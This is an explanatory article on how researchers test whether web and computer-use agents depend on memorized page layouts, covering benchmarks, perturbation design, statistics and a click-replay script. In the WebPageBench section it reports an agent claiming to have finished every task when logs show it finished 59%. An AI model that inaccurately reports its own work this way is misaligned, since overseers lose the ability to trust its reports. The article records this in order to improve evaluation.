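# Testing whether web and computer-use agents rely on memorized page layouts

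## How agents see a page, and how they could come to depend on its layout

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. A computer-use agent does the same on a whole computer or phone. Researchers compare these agents by the share of test tasks they complete. Many of the tests run on fixed snapshots, which are recorded pages or self-hosted copies of a site or app that start in the same state every time. Developers also train agents on such snapshots. A real shop's site may move its buttons, rename its menus or add a banner across the top in December, but a snapshot of it stays the same. An agent can therefore score well on a snapshot either because it reads the screen or because it has learned where things are.

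An agent relies on layout when it chooses an action based on where an element used to be instead of what the current screen shows. Researchers test for this with interface perturbations. They change how a site or app looks or where its elements are placed, keep the task and its correct outcome the same, and compare the results. What they can learn from this depends first on the agent's input, because a change that is not in the input cannot affect what the model does.

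### One step of a run

Suppose a customer asks an agent to move a delivery from Tuesday to Friday. The agent has opened the shop's list of orders and now has to press the "Change date" button beside the right one. Software called the harness connects the model to the browser. It captures the page, sends the capture to the model with the customer's request, carries out the action the model returns, and captures the page again. The model often gets only the latest page and its own earlier responses. Several full pages can overflow a model's input or confuse it, as Ishmam and Marino (2026) explain in *TIMEWARP*, a benchmark that presents three websites in six designs each.

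The capture comes in one or more of four formats. A screenshot is the image a person would see. The DOM (document object model) is the tree of elements the browser builds from the page's code. The accessibility tree is a shorter text list of the page's elements, made for screen readers. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a subset of the DOM that gives each element's role, text and properties, so the button on the order page would be a single line with a number, the word "button" and the label "Change date". A set-of-marks is a screenshot with a numbered label on each clickable element.

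Those labels can come from two places. BrowserGym, a common harness for web agents, supplies a bounding box for every element. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) notes that these boxes match the screenshot's pixels exactly, which makes the labels easy to draw. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a benchmark for agents on Windows, takes its labels from the accessibility tree in some configurations and from image models that detect buttons and icons in others.

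The model outputs either screen coordinates or an element's identifier. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), the agent writes a line of Python such as click(300, 540), and a mouse-control library moves the pointer there. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* works similarly. The model returns a left click with a pair of coordinates, and the developer's application performs it and reports the result. With an identifier, the model doesn't need to give coordinates. If the text list in WebArena shows an "Add to Cart" button as element 1582, the command "click 1582" presses it. *WorkArena* (2024), the benchmark of office tasks that introduced BrowserGym, allows both kinds of action.

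When an agent names an element hidden behind an open menu, BrowserGym returns an error message with the next observation, and the agent can correct itself. A click at coordinates instead lands on whatever is under the pointer. Anthropic's tool lets the model return several actions in one response, which the application runs in order. An agent that sends "click Change date, click Friday, click Save" as one batch has chosen where to click for Friday and Save before the calendar opens, so the batch works only if the model predicts the next screen correctly.

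Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, measured the effect of format alone. They wrote 2,910 short tasks, each about one interface component such as a date picker or a slider, and ran them in one harness, changing only what the model received and how it indicated where to act. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks with the accessibility tree and a screenshot, but 48.9% when it had only the screenshot and had to give coordinates. The page layouts were the same in both conditions, so reliance on layout cannot explain the 34-point gap. The likelier cause is weak grounding, the skill of finding the point on the screen that an instruction refers to. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with coordinates (83.8%) than with the tree (81.5%). Comparisons between an old interface and a new one therefore need to use the same format for both.

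### Which changes reach which observation

The DOM and the accessibility tree leave out some of what a rendered page shows. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list overlapping elements, background colors, fonts and the contents of images among the things that only a screenshot conveys. Switching the shop to a dark theme therefore changes the input to an agent that works from screenshots, but not to one that works from the accessibility tree.

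A page's code lists its elements in one order, but a stylesheet can display them in another. If a developer reorders the code and adjusts the stylesheet to compensate, the screenshot stays the same but the text list changes order. The identifiers change too, because the harness generates them by walking through the tree. In a sample page from *TIMEWARP*, the identifier numbers rise line by line, so an extra banner at the top of the code would renumber everything below it.

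| Change to the order page | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Set-of-marks with labels from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark theme | Changes | Stays the same | New colors, same numbers |
| Stylesheet moves the button | Changes | Stays the same | Same number in a new place |
| Code in a new order, old look kept | Stays the same | New order and new numbers | Same places, new numbers |
| Label in another language | Changes | Changes | New text, same numbers |
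| Icon in place of the words "Change date" | Changes | Stays the same if the icon has the same text name | New picture, same number |

Some harnesses make these distinctions less clear. If a developer adds bounding boxes to the text, moving a button on the screen also changes the text. If an image model places the labels, a color change can alter which elements are labeled.

Real redesigns also combine several changes, which can have opposite effects on how hard a page is to use. The oldest designs in *TIMEWARP* have search boxes at the bottom of the page and long articles without a table of contents, which makes them hard to use by eye. But their code and accessibility trees tend to be simpler than those of modern pages, and Ishmam and Marino note that this can make the older designs easier for an agent that works from text.

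### Recorded pages, hosted copies and virtual machines

Researchers saved fixed copies of web pages for agents well before language models could operate websites. *World of Bits* (2017) had crowdworkers demonstrate tasks on real websites and cached the network traffic, so that the tasks stayed reproducible as the live web changed.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used recording on a larger scale, collecting over 2,000 tasks from 137 websites and the actions that crowdworkers took to complete them. According to *Region4Web* (2026), each action refers to an element in a stored DOM snapshot of the page at that step. The agent receives a recorded page and names the next element, without operating the site, and the scorer compares its choice with the recorded one. Zhou and colleagues object that the agent can reach only the pages that someone stored, and Xie and colleagues object that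 scoring against demonstrations penalizes other correct routes to the same goal. Stored pages do have the advantage of preserving the original page structures. A later variant, Mind2Web-Live, identifies its pages by address alone, and according to *Region4Web* those sites have since changed so much that nobody can recover the original structures.

WebArena uses working sites instead of recordings. Zhou and colleagues built a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system from open-source software, filled them with data from their real counterparts and wrote 812 tasks. The agent can navigate freely, and the scorer checks the outcome, for instance whether the right database entry has changed. Scripts reset every site to the same starting state. The team wanted to avoid CAPTCHAs and unpredictable content changes, which make it hard to compare agents fairly over time.

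REAL, a 2025 benchmark, imitates well-known commercial sites. The survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) reports that REAL has eleven simulated websites with deterministic snapshots. *WAREX* (2025), a study of agent reliability that uses all 112 of REAL's tasks, names sites such as Omnizon (imitating Amazon), Udriver (Uber) and NetworkIn (LinkedIn).

OSWorld fixes the starting state of an entire computer. Each of its 369 tasks has a configuration file that names a snapshot of a virtual machine, which is a stored record of the machine's complete state. The harness restores that state, opens the files or browser tabs the task needs, and sets the window sizes. Every attempt at a task therefore begins from the same arrangement, except when the task is about something that changes from day to day, such as a paper's citation count. For those tasks, the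 scorer looks up the current value.

The size and complexity of website clones help to explain why these benchmarks offer one design per site. Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenApps* that a full clone can need more than 100 GB of memory, and that its complexity makes its design hard to alter deliberately. WebArena's copy of Wikipedia takes up 89 GB of disk space, so Ishmam and Marino estimate that six designs of it would need about half a terabyte.

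### Copies of commercial sites for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, describes several startups that build websites for this purpose. One of them, a company named AGI, copied the United Airlines site so closely that United's lawyers sent a takedown notice. Its founder, Div Garg, removed the logo and renamed the copy "Fly Unified". The company has also cloned Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail, as Omnizon, Staynb and Go Mail. Garg says that training needs thousands of agents on a site at once, and that a real site would block them.

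The name Omnizon thus appears both among REAL's test sites and among a company's training replicas. None of these accounts shows that a laboratory trained an agent on the same pages it later reported scores for, but the overlap makes it harder to assume that a replica is unfamiliar to every agent that visits it.

Larger companies describe similar methods. Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* explains that the company's Nova Act agent learns by trial and error in replica environments, and its *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* lists building synthetic practice sites among the core problems of such training. Scale AI documents a "Sephora-style" shop among its synthetic sites, with a command that resets everything. heise online's *Learning environments for training AI agents* reports that large AI companies and many startups are trying to create such environments.

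The most detailed public account is of Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a set of twelve synthetic training sites and apps that includes mail, banking, health records and holiday rentals. In the project's technical report, Microsoft (2026) says the live web cannot supply this kind of training because it does not reset, throttles automated visitors, and offers no reliable record of whether a task succeeded. Microsoft's copies stay fixed in time and data, so a task is the same on every attempt. This makes the reward reliable, but it also gives a model many chances to learn one arrangement of buttons.

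### What an agent could have learned from a snapshot

Success on a snapshot of a site cannot show whether an agent relies on what it sees on each page. In WebArena's formal description, the site is deterministic, so each state and action lead to exactly one next state. Apart from noise such as loading times, the starting state s₀ and the agent's earlier actions a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ therefore determine the page oₜ that it observes at step t. An agent that has learned the right actions for a task could choose every one of them without using oₜ, and it would earn the same reward as an agent that reads each page carefully.

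Behavior cloning, which trains a model to imitate recorded successful runs, also allows the model to memorize layouts. If the recorded action at the third step of the delivery task is always a click at (640, 410), the model can reduce its training error either by learning to find the button or by memorizing the coordinates. Whether agents take this shortcut has to be tested, and the answer may depend on what they have memorized.

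Absolute coordinates are the most fragile thing an agent can memorize. A banner, a narrower window or one more order in the list moves "Change date" away from (640, 410), and the click misses. Only agents that output coordinates can depend on layout this way.

An agent may instead have learned a position in a list, such as that the right order comes first or that "Change date" is the second button in its row. This still works if the shop adds a banner or a dark theme, but it fails if the shop sorts its orders differently or puts "Cancel" ahead of "Change date". Agents that read text are as vulnerable to this as agents that look at screenshots. Remembering an element's identifier has the same weakness, because identifiers are numbered by counting through the tree.

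An agent may also rely on a fixed sequence of steps. For example, it opens the orders, picks one, presses "Change date", chooses Friday and saves. Even if it finds each button by its label, wherever the button is, it may fail when the shop adds a confirmation page or shows a pop-up. At the extreme, a script can replay stored clicks without looking at the screen. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built such a script in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* to show how well this can work on static benchmarks.

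Unlike the details of a single snapshot, general conventions hold across many sites. Search boxes tend to sit at the top of a page, and "Save" tends to come at the end of a form. Designers follow such conventions partly because they build from the same components. Guan and colleagues drew their 97 component types from published guidelines for common controls and from the inventories of widely used component libraries. An agent that knows the conventions can make a good first guess about where to find things on a shopping site it has never visited. It may have learned some of them from ordinary text. WebArena's code-hosting site runs on GitLab software, so a model trained on GitLab's documentation could know the menus before using the site.

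The delivery task ends at a date picker, and Microsoft tested whether a model trained on some kinds of date picker could use others. It trained the model on six kinds in ten settings and kept ten other kinds for testing, including scroll wheels and calendar heatmaps. Success rose from 60.0% to 82.6% on the familiar kinds and from 34.0% to 54.0% on the unfamiliar ones. Microsoft concludes that the model had learned "a rule, not a layout", and the nearly equal gains support that. But the trained model still failed on almost half of the unfamiliar tasks, and the gap in success between familiar and unfamiliar kinds did not shrink.

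A layout convention harms an agent only when the agent follows it despite what the page shows. On the old designs in *TIMEWARP* that place the search box at the bottom, an agent may look at the top first, find nothing there and scroll down, which takes one extra step. If it clicks on the empty top bar anyway, it has relied on the layout it expected.

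## How a perturbation test is built, and what a fall in success can mean

Most failures after a redesign are harder to explain than an agent clicking on an empty bar because search boxes are usually there. The agent may have gone to where an element used to be, or the new page may take more steps. Researchers therefore try to change only one thing between two runs, check whether success fell by more than chance would explain, and then look for the cause.

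### Making two versions of one task

The test starts with a request that makes sense on every version of a site, such as "Move my delivery to Friday" for an online shop. "Press the green button on the right" is unsuitable because a redesign can move or recolor the button. The success condition must also apply to every version, so it should be based on the shop's records, such as a delivery date of Friday in its database.

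*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) contains six Russian-language mock sites built for this kind of comparison, including a hotel search and a rail ticket office. When an agent selects a city or adds a ticket to the basket, the site logs an event. Each task lists the events and details that the log must contain. A task to buy an economy-fare ticket from Moscow to St. Petersburg has seven conditions. An agent that buys the ticket at the wrong fare meets six of them but scores zero. The team removed brand names and gave the pages neutral addresses so that a model could not recognize a famous site and follow steps it already knew.

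Researchers need the log because an agent's own report can be badly wrong. In the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6 Luna reported finishing all 152 tasks, but according to the log, it had finished only 59% of them. In another harness, OpenHands, the same model reported finishing 63.8% of tasks and actually finished 62.5%. A researcher who relied on the OpenManus reports would conclude that interface changes never hurt the agent.

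The researchers keep the request and the success condition fixed and change one feature. WebPageBench has settings for eight kinds of control and for the color theme. The hotel site normally offers a pop-up calendar, and a setting can replace it with a calendar that is always visible, a single field for the whole stay, or a box for typed dates. All four record the same event when the agent picks a date, so the success condition still works unchanged. The team wrote 65 tasks by hand and copied 25 of them to make 87 variants. Of the variants, 82 change one setting, with 70 replacing a control and 12 switching to a dark theme. The other five change three controls that share a screen on the document-storage site.

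Changing even one setting can alter several things at once. Emelyanov and colleagues note that replacing a control also changes the DOM structure, number of actions and screen coordinates. On the rail site, for example, an agent can click a date in the calendar, but with the browser's own date field it has to convert "4 October 2026" into the numeric format that the field expects. Ishmam and Marino change much more. Their six designs share the same goals and data, but each has its own code and sometimes its own order of steps, so they can attribute a fall in success to the design as a whole, but not to the position of a button.

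A change to the interface can also alter the correct answer. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) runs each of six websites in five languages from the same code and database. It converts prices into the local currency, so it has to recalculate every answer that depends on a price.

Test builders then have to check that the changed task is still solvable. For LoWAgent, human verifiers carry out each task. DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues' benchmark of 15 phone apps, has over 3.2 million configurations, so they use software instead. The software removes impossible tasks, such as a transfer larger than the account balance, and makes sure that any data it adds for a task fit what the app already contains. It also runs the success check before the agent acts and discards any configuration that passes, because an agent could succeed there by doing nothing. Tasks can also expire because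 booking sites disable past dates, so WebPageBench moves the dates in the request and the success conditions forward together.

The original and perturbed versions need to be tested with the same model, harness, time limit and number of attempts. The harness alone can change scores substantially. On WebPageBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 82.2% in OpenManus and 57.2% in OpenHands on identical tasks.

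For the comparison itself, Emelyanov and colleagues define a sensitivity gap for a harness h and a setting w:

Δ(h, w) = EMS(h, D(w)) − EMS(h, V(w))

EMS, the event-match score, is the share of tasks whose conditions are all met. D(w) is the set of original tasks that have a variant on setting w, and V(w) is the set of those variants. If an agent completes 80% of the originals and 60% of the variants, the gap is 20 points. The paper defines this gap but does not report it, because each published submission gives one score for all 152 tasks, without separating originals from variants. These scores therefore do not show whether any of the 24 model-harness combinations depends on the form of a control.

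Anyone who calculates the gap should pair each variant with its own original. If a hotel task has three date variants and a rail task has two, the hotel task counts for more in V(w) than in D(w). A difference between the two averages could then come partly from the mix of tasks.

### Counting what changed

Suppose researchers rearrange an app's buttons and run an agent once on each of 200 tasks in both layouts. The agent succeeds on 140 tasks in the old layout and 134 in the new one. The net change, which is the success rate on the original minus the success rate on the changed version, is 3 percentage points. The agent went from success to failure on 30 tasks and from failure to success on 24, so most of these changes cancel out in the net figure. The flip rate is the share of matched cases whose outcome changed in either direction, here 54 of 200, or 27%.

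McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. If the new layout neither helps nor hurts, about as many tasks should get worse as get better. If b tasks got worse and c got better, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and researchers usually call the result significant when it exceeds 3.84. The first column below shows the example. In the second, the same 30 tasks got worse but only 6 got better.

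| | 30 worse, 24 better | 30 worse, 6 better |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | 3 points | 12 points |
| Flip rate | 27% | 18% |
| McNemar's statistic | 36/54 = 0.67 | 576/36 = 16 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the net change | −4 to 10 points | 6 to 18 points |

The second agent's outcome changed on fewer tasks, but the evidence that the perturbation harmed it is much stronger. Real results can look like the first column. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) restyled web pages in *GUI-Perturbed*, and 378 of their models' answers became wrong while 320 became right.

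Agents choose their actions partly at random, so two runs of the same task can end differently even when the page has not changed. If an agent completes a task with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). *After the Fix* (2026), a study of how agents reuse corrected experience, calculates this quantity for each condition. An agent that completes each task with probability 0.84 would show a flip rate of about 27% on an unchanged interface, so a flip rate of 27% does not mean that the layout affected 27% of the tasks.

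Researchers can measure this background flip rate by running the agent twice on the original interface. If those two runs give a flip rate of 25%, a flip rate of 27% between the original and new layouts is unremarkable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

A result below the threshold also doesn't show that the layout had no effect. In the first column, the interval still includes a fall of 10 points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) advises researchers to report intervals and effect sizes instead of a verdict of significant or not significant, partly because readers often take a lack of significance as proof of no difference.

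Small test sets make this problem worse. WebPageBench has 12 dark-theme variants. Suppose an agent attempts each pair once, and five successes become failures under the dark theme, with no change the other way. Its success rate would fall by 42 percentage points, but the exact version of McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

When a site has more than two versions, researchers can also report the range, which is the success rate on the best version minus the rate on the worst. The range tends to grow with the number of versions, even when the versions are equally hard. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of 200 tasks in each of six versions. Chance alone produces an average range of about 9 points. The range across six runs on a single version is a fair baseline for comparison.

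### Why a few attempts per task mislead

Agent runs are slow and expensive, so researchers often attempt each task only a few times. With three attempts, a task's measured success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Researchers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The interval's coverage is the share of experiments in which it actually contains the true rate.

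The textbook formula for a confidence interval on a success rate, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/R), where p̂ is the measured success rate, R is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the agent succeeds three times out of three, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that three attempts are enough to show the agent never fails. Most DigiWorld configurations give all successes or all failures, so most of their Wald intervals have no width. In a simulation based on those results, D'Oro and colleagues found that Wald intervals from three attempts contained the true rate only 25% of the time.

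They recommend the Wilson interval, which has these values:

center = (p̂ + z²/2R) / (1 + z²/R)

half-width = [z / (1 + z²/R)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R²)

The formula pulls the center of the interval toward 50% and keeps some width even when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Three successes out of three give an interval from 44% to 100%, and three failures give 0% to 56%. These intervals overlap, so a single task that goes from three successes on the old layout to three failures on the new one is still weak evidence. In the same simulation, the Wilson interval had coverage close to 95% even with one attempt.

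A score for a whole benchmark needs another method because its attempts are not independent. Ten attempts at one easy task provide little evidence about how an agent does on the others. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the collected results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms the interval. D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task templates within each app, then configurations within each template, then attempts within each configuration.

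The team tested the bootstrap on simulated benchmarks with 15 apps, eight task templates per app, 27 configurations per template and three attempts at each configuration. When the bootstrap redrew only the attempts, its intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and also redrawing the templates raised it to 95%. Redrawing the templates helped so much because they differed widely in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 25 points, compared with 5 points for configurations. The team took both standard deviations from DigiWorld results.

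The size of the improvement depends on those values. In a second simulation, with a standard deviation of 8 points between templates, redrawing only the attempts gave 60% coverage. The full procedure gave 100%, so its intervals were wider than necessary. The full procedure also keeps the 15 apps fixed, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty about how an agent would do on other apps.

Agarwal and colleagues had found similar problems in research on game-playing programs, where three to ten training runs per game were common. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. One algorithm that looked worse in the published scores may have been better. Reliable comparisons of median scores needed roughly 50 to 100 runs.

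A perturbation test avoids part of the problem by using the same tasks on both interfaces, so a hard task lowers both scores. But results still vary randomly between attempts. D'Oro and colleagues estimate that with three attempts, this randomness accounts for almost all of the measured variation between configurations of the same task.

Variants of the same task are not independent cases either. If 200 cases are 50 tasks with four variants each, a simple McNemar's test overstates the evidence whenever an agent tends to fail all four variants together. The bootstrap should then resample whole tasks with all their variants, as *After the Fix* does with its targets and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with reworded versions of a question.

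### Four causes of a real fall

If success falls by more than chance would explain, the agent may have relied on layout and gone to remembered positions, but other causes can produce the same fall.

The new interface may be harder for anyone to use. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 74% of ten-step tasks but only 65% of fourteen-step tasks, so four extra clicks would lower its success rate even if it read every page carefully. Time limits have a similar effect, since any run that does not finish in time scores zero on WebPageBench.

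An unfamiliar appearance can also cause failures. An agent may search the whole screen and still not recognize a button because it has rarely seen one drawn that way. This is a weakness in perception, and it can occur when no element has moved. Finally, the change may have broken the task or the harness, so that even a correct click does nothing.

The causes predict different results on three checks:

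| Cause of the fall | People using the new version | Where the wrong clicks land | The same model before it trained on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered positions | Do about as well as before | Where the target used to be | Falls less |
| Harder interface | Do worse or take longer | No particular place | Falls about as much |
| Unfamiliar appearance | Do about as well as before | On other elements that look like the target | Falls about as much, unless it learned the old look in that training |
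| Broken task or harness | Cannot finish if the task is broken, but can if only the harness is | Often on the right element, without effect | Also fails |

In a human baseline, people attempt the same tasks on both versions. This is most useful for agents that work from screenshots, which show what a person sees. It is less useful for agents that work from text, because pages that are awkward for people, like the old designs in *TIMEWARP*, can be easy for these agents.

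The position of wrong clicks is the most direct evidence of reliance on layout. Researchers need to record where the target was in the old version of the page and count how many wrong clicks land there in the new one. Wang and colleagues noticed such clicks after they zoomed pages out, but did not report a count.

Counting clicks on a button's old position can mislead if the redesign puts another button there. If "Change date" and "Cancel" swap places, an agent that presses "Cancel" may be relying on the old layout or confusing the two labels. Leaving the old position empty removes that ambiguity, because an agent that reads the screen has little reason to click on blank space. For an agent that names elements, researchers can check whether it returns the old identifier or picks the element now in the old place in the list.

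Running the same model with text and with screenshots helps locate the cause of a fall in success. This is most useful for changes that appear only in the screenshot, such as a button moved by a stylesheet. If success falls only with screenshots, the task evidently still works and the cause is visual. If it falls equally with both, a broken task or a fault in the harness becomes more likely. Comparing the size of the two falls is more informative than comparing success rates on the changed page, because a model's success can differ between formats even on an unchanged page, as GPT-5 mini's did in *ComponentBench*.

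This check cannot separate position from appearance, because a screenshot contains both. Researchers can separate them with two more versions, one that changes only the button's position and one that changes only its style.

Broken tasks tend to fail in the same way for every agent. D'Oro and colleagues found eight shopping tasks in MobileWorld, another phone benchmark, that failed with the same error message in every run of every model. They left these tasks out of their evaluation. A perturbation test should also be checked for broken tasks, because failures on a few tasks that break only in the new version would look like a fall in the agent's ability.

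The last check compares a model's success on the old and new versions of a site, before and after it trains on the old one. Suppose the model completes 40% of tasks on the old version and 38% on the new one before training, and 70% and 45% afterward. The fall between versions grows from 2 points to 25. The new version is no harder than it was, so the extra 23 points very probably come from something the model learned about the old one. Ishmam and Marino report that text-based agents become brittle in this way after fine-tuning on a single version.

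The comparison works only if the untrained model succeeds often enough for its score to fall measurably. Llama 3.1 8B completed 0.7% of the *TIMEWARP* tasks before training, so no redesign could have lowered its score by more than 0.7 percentage points. A larger fall after training also does not show whether the model learned the position of a button, the look of the site or the order of steps. Distinguishing these requires the record of its clicks on the new version.

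## Replaying recorded clicks without looking at the screen

In May 2026, D'Oro and colleagues at Meta described a script of about 1 MB that stores an agent's clicks from one successful run of each task in a benchmark and replays them. The script never receives a screenshot, so it cannot read a label or detect that a button has moved. On two benchmarks with fixed starting states, it scored at least as high as the models whose runs it replayed.

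### The script and its scores

To build the script, the team ran a leading model on every task and saved the taps, keystrokes and scrolls from one successful run of each. When a task comes up again, the script repeats the saved actions in order.

| Benchmark | Model that supplied the recordings | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
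| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The OSWorld result is effectively a tie, since the gap of half a percentage point is about two of its 369 tasks. The script's lead on MobileWorld is larger, about eight of the 96 tasks. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores.

The team left out 105 MobileWorld tasks for technical reasons. Forty needed outside services for which the team had no credentials, 57 relied on chat and social-network servers that kept failing, and eight were the broken shopping tasks. The model and the script attempted the same 96 remaining tasks, so the comparison is fair, but neither score describes the whole benchmark. Some of these tasks use the live web, so the subset can change over time.

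On DigiWorld, where the data, theme, starting screen and details of the request vary, the script failed more than nine times out of ten.

### Why the script can beat its source

Selection gives the script an advantage because it contains only runs that passed the benchmark's own success check, while a model's success rate also counts its failed attempts.

Suppose a model completes task i with probability pᵢ and makes k independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so the team obtains at least one successful recording with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. If the task always starts in the same state and the software always responds to the same actions in the same way, a recording that worked once will work again. The script then succeeds on exactly those tasks for which it has a recording. Averaged over N tasks, its expected success rate is:

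E[replay success] = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The right-hand side is pass@k, a common measure of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Take a benchmark of two tasks, one that the model completes 90% of the time and one that it completes 20% of the time, with four attempts at each:

| | Easy task (p = 0.9) | Hard task (p = 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, one attempt | 90% | 20% | 55% |
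| Script built from four attempts | 1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99% | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59.04% | 79.5% |

Most of the script's advantage comes from the hard task. With 20 attempts instead of four, the script would have a 98.8% chance of completing it. If the model completes every task at least occasionally, a script can get arbitrarily close to a perfect score given enough attempts.

The script gains nothing on tasks that the model always completes or never completes, and nothing on any task if k is 1. The tie on OSWorld could mean that the team made few attempts per task, or that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent from one attempt to the next. It could also mean that some recordings failed when replayed, which cancelled out the gains. The paper does not state k, so the formula cannot be checked against the scores.

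Real software only approximately meets the formula's assumptions. For example, a page may load more slowly than it did during the recording, so a click comes before the button appears. If each recording works again with probability r, the expected score falls to r times pass@k. In the two-task example, an r of 0.9 would lower the script's score from 79.5% to 71.6%. D'Oro and colleagues acknowledge small mismatches of this kind.

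Successful runs can be harder to reuse than the formula suggests. In *PreAct*, Li (2026) had a language model convert successful runs into small programs that check the screen before each action. Some of these programs ran to their last step without completing the task. One filled in a contact form and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared in the phone's address book. On six OSWorld tasks, an agent that stored such programs without testing them completed an average of 2.4 fewer tasks on its second pass than on its first. Li attributes these failures mainly to the conversion into programs, which Meta's script avoids by repeating the original actions. The failures are therefore weak evidence against the assumption that the software behaves the same way each time.

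D'Oro and colleagues also use the formula to argue against reporting pass@k for computer-use agents. Researchers introduced the measure for code generation, where a program that fails its tests can be thrown away, but a failed run in an email app may already have sent a message to the wrong person. They also argue that on a static benchmark, pass@k measures the capacity to memorize rather than the agent's ability. That overstates the case, because the model has to complete a task once before there is anything to store. A high pass@k shows that a model can find a solution, but a customer who gives an agent one attempt needs to know how often it succeeds the first time.

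### What DigiWorld varies

DigiWorld has 387 task templates, such as "Send an amount to a recipient", across its 15 Android apps. Each app has about ten sets of data, ten themes and ten starting screens. The table gives an example of each kind of variation and one way it could make a recording fail.

| What varies | Example | How a recording could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the request | Send $50 or $200 | The script types the old amount, even if every tap lands correctly |
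| Data in the app | 3 contacts or 50 | The recipient is elsewhere in the list |
| Theme | Colors, fonts and spacing | Wider spacing moves a button, though a new color alone has no effect |
| Starting screen | Home page or settings | The first tap lands on the wrong page |

Of ten existing benchmarks that the team rated, only OpenApps fully met its standard for varying several such features independently.

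DigiWorld automatically checks for tasks that are impossible or already completed. This matters for the replay result because broken tasks would have made the script's score lower than it should be. But the checks examine the app's database, so they would not catch a theme that made a button unreadable.

The team also measured how much the models' own success depended on each kind of variation. It compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect, such as the same payment, contacts and starting screen in a light theme and a dark one. For each pair it took the difference in success rate, ignored the sign, and averaged the results:

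mean shift = average of |p̂₁ − p̂₂| over all matched pairs

Mean shifts in success rate ranged from 9 to 21 percentage points across the three models tested (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro). Claude's success rate shifted by an average of 18.6 points when the details of the request changed, 17.1 when the data changed, 16.1 when the theme changed and 14.4 when the starting screen changed. The shifts varied more between apps than between kinds of variation. Changing the theme shifted Claude's success rate by an average of 5.1 points in one shopping app and 30.8 points in the video app.

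Claude's mean shift of 16 points under a new theme doesn't show that the theme lowers its success rate by that much. The shift is measured without its sign, so it counts improvements and declines alike, and random variation between attempts can only push it up. If an agent had a 90% chance of completing a task in either theme and made three attempts in each, its two measured success rates would differ by 15 points on average, even though the theme had no effect. This randomness accounts for almost all of the measured variation between DigiWorld configurations, so the mean shifts are poor evidence of how much a model depends on any one feature of the interface.

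In a talk about the paper, D'Oro emphasized the worst cases more and described frontier models as "pretty bad" at coping with them. Chance is most likely to have exaggerated the largest shifts. Repeating the worst pairs with many more attempts would show how many of these shifts are real.

### Which change stopped the script

The script's low score on DigiWorld is partly due to layout, but the experiment cannot show how much, because the paper reports only one replay score, with all four kinds of variation switched on. A script that types $50 when the customer asked for $200 fails even if no button has moved.

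The paper also doesn't report a replay score for DigiWorld with the variation switched off. The benchmark is deterministic in that setting, so the formula predicts that the script would do at least as well as its source. Without that score, we can only compare 6.9% on DigiWorld with 71.1% on OSWorld, and the two benchmarks have different tasks and run on different devices.

The script failed almost every task that involved searching or filtering. It still completed a few tasks, such as opening a list of contacts or logging out, because their controls stayed in the same place in every configuration. An interface perturbation therefore has to move the element the agent needs. If the "Log out" button stays in place while everything around it changes, an agent that has memorized its position will pass the test.

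A recording can fail when only the details of a request change. *DeltaReplay* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Android apps. It replayed successful runs unaltered on 22 tasks that used the same template with different values, such as another name or date. The recordings completed two tasks (9.1%), while an ordinary agent completed 14 (63.6%). The apps had not been redesigned, but the different values may still have moved some items. These recordings also identify elements by number, so a longer list could have sent a tap to the wrong row.

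Bai and colleagues then built a system that repeats a recorded step when the screen matches, replaces old values with new ones, and leaves the remaining steps to the agent. It completed 19 of the 22 tasks, and more than half of its steps came from the recordings. This suggests that much of each recorded route was still usable, even though replaying the whole recording failed. The team ran each task once and had a language model judge success from screenshots. Where AndroidWorld's own checks worked, they agreed with the team's success labels in 91.5% of runs, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the 12-task gap between the unaltered recordings and the ordinary agent.

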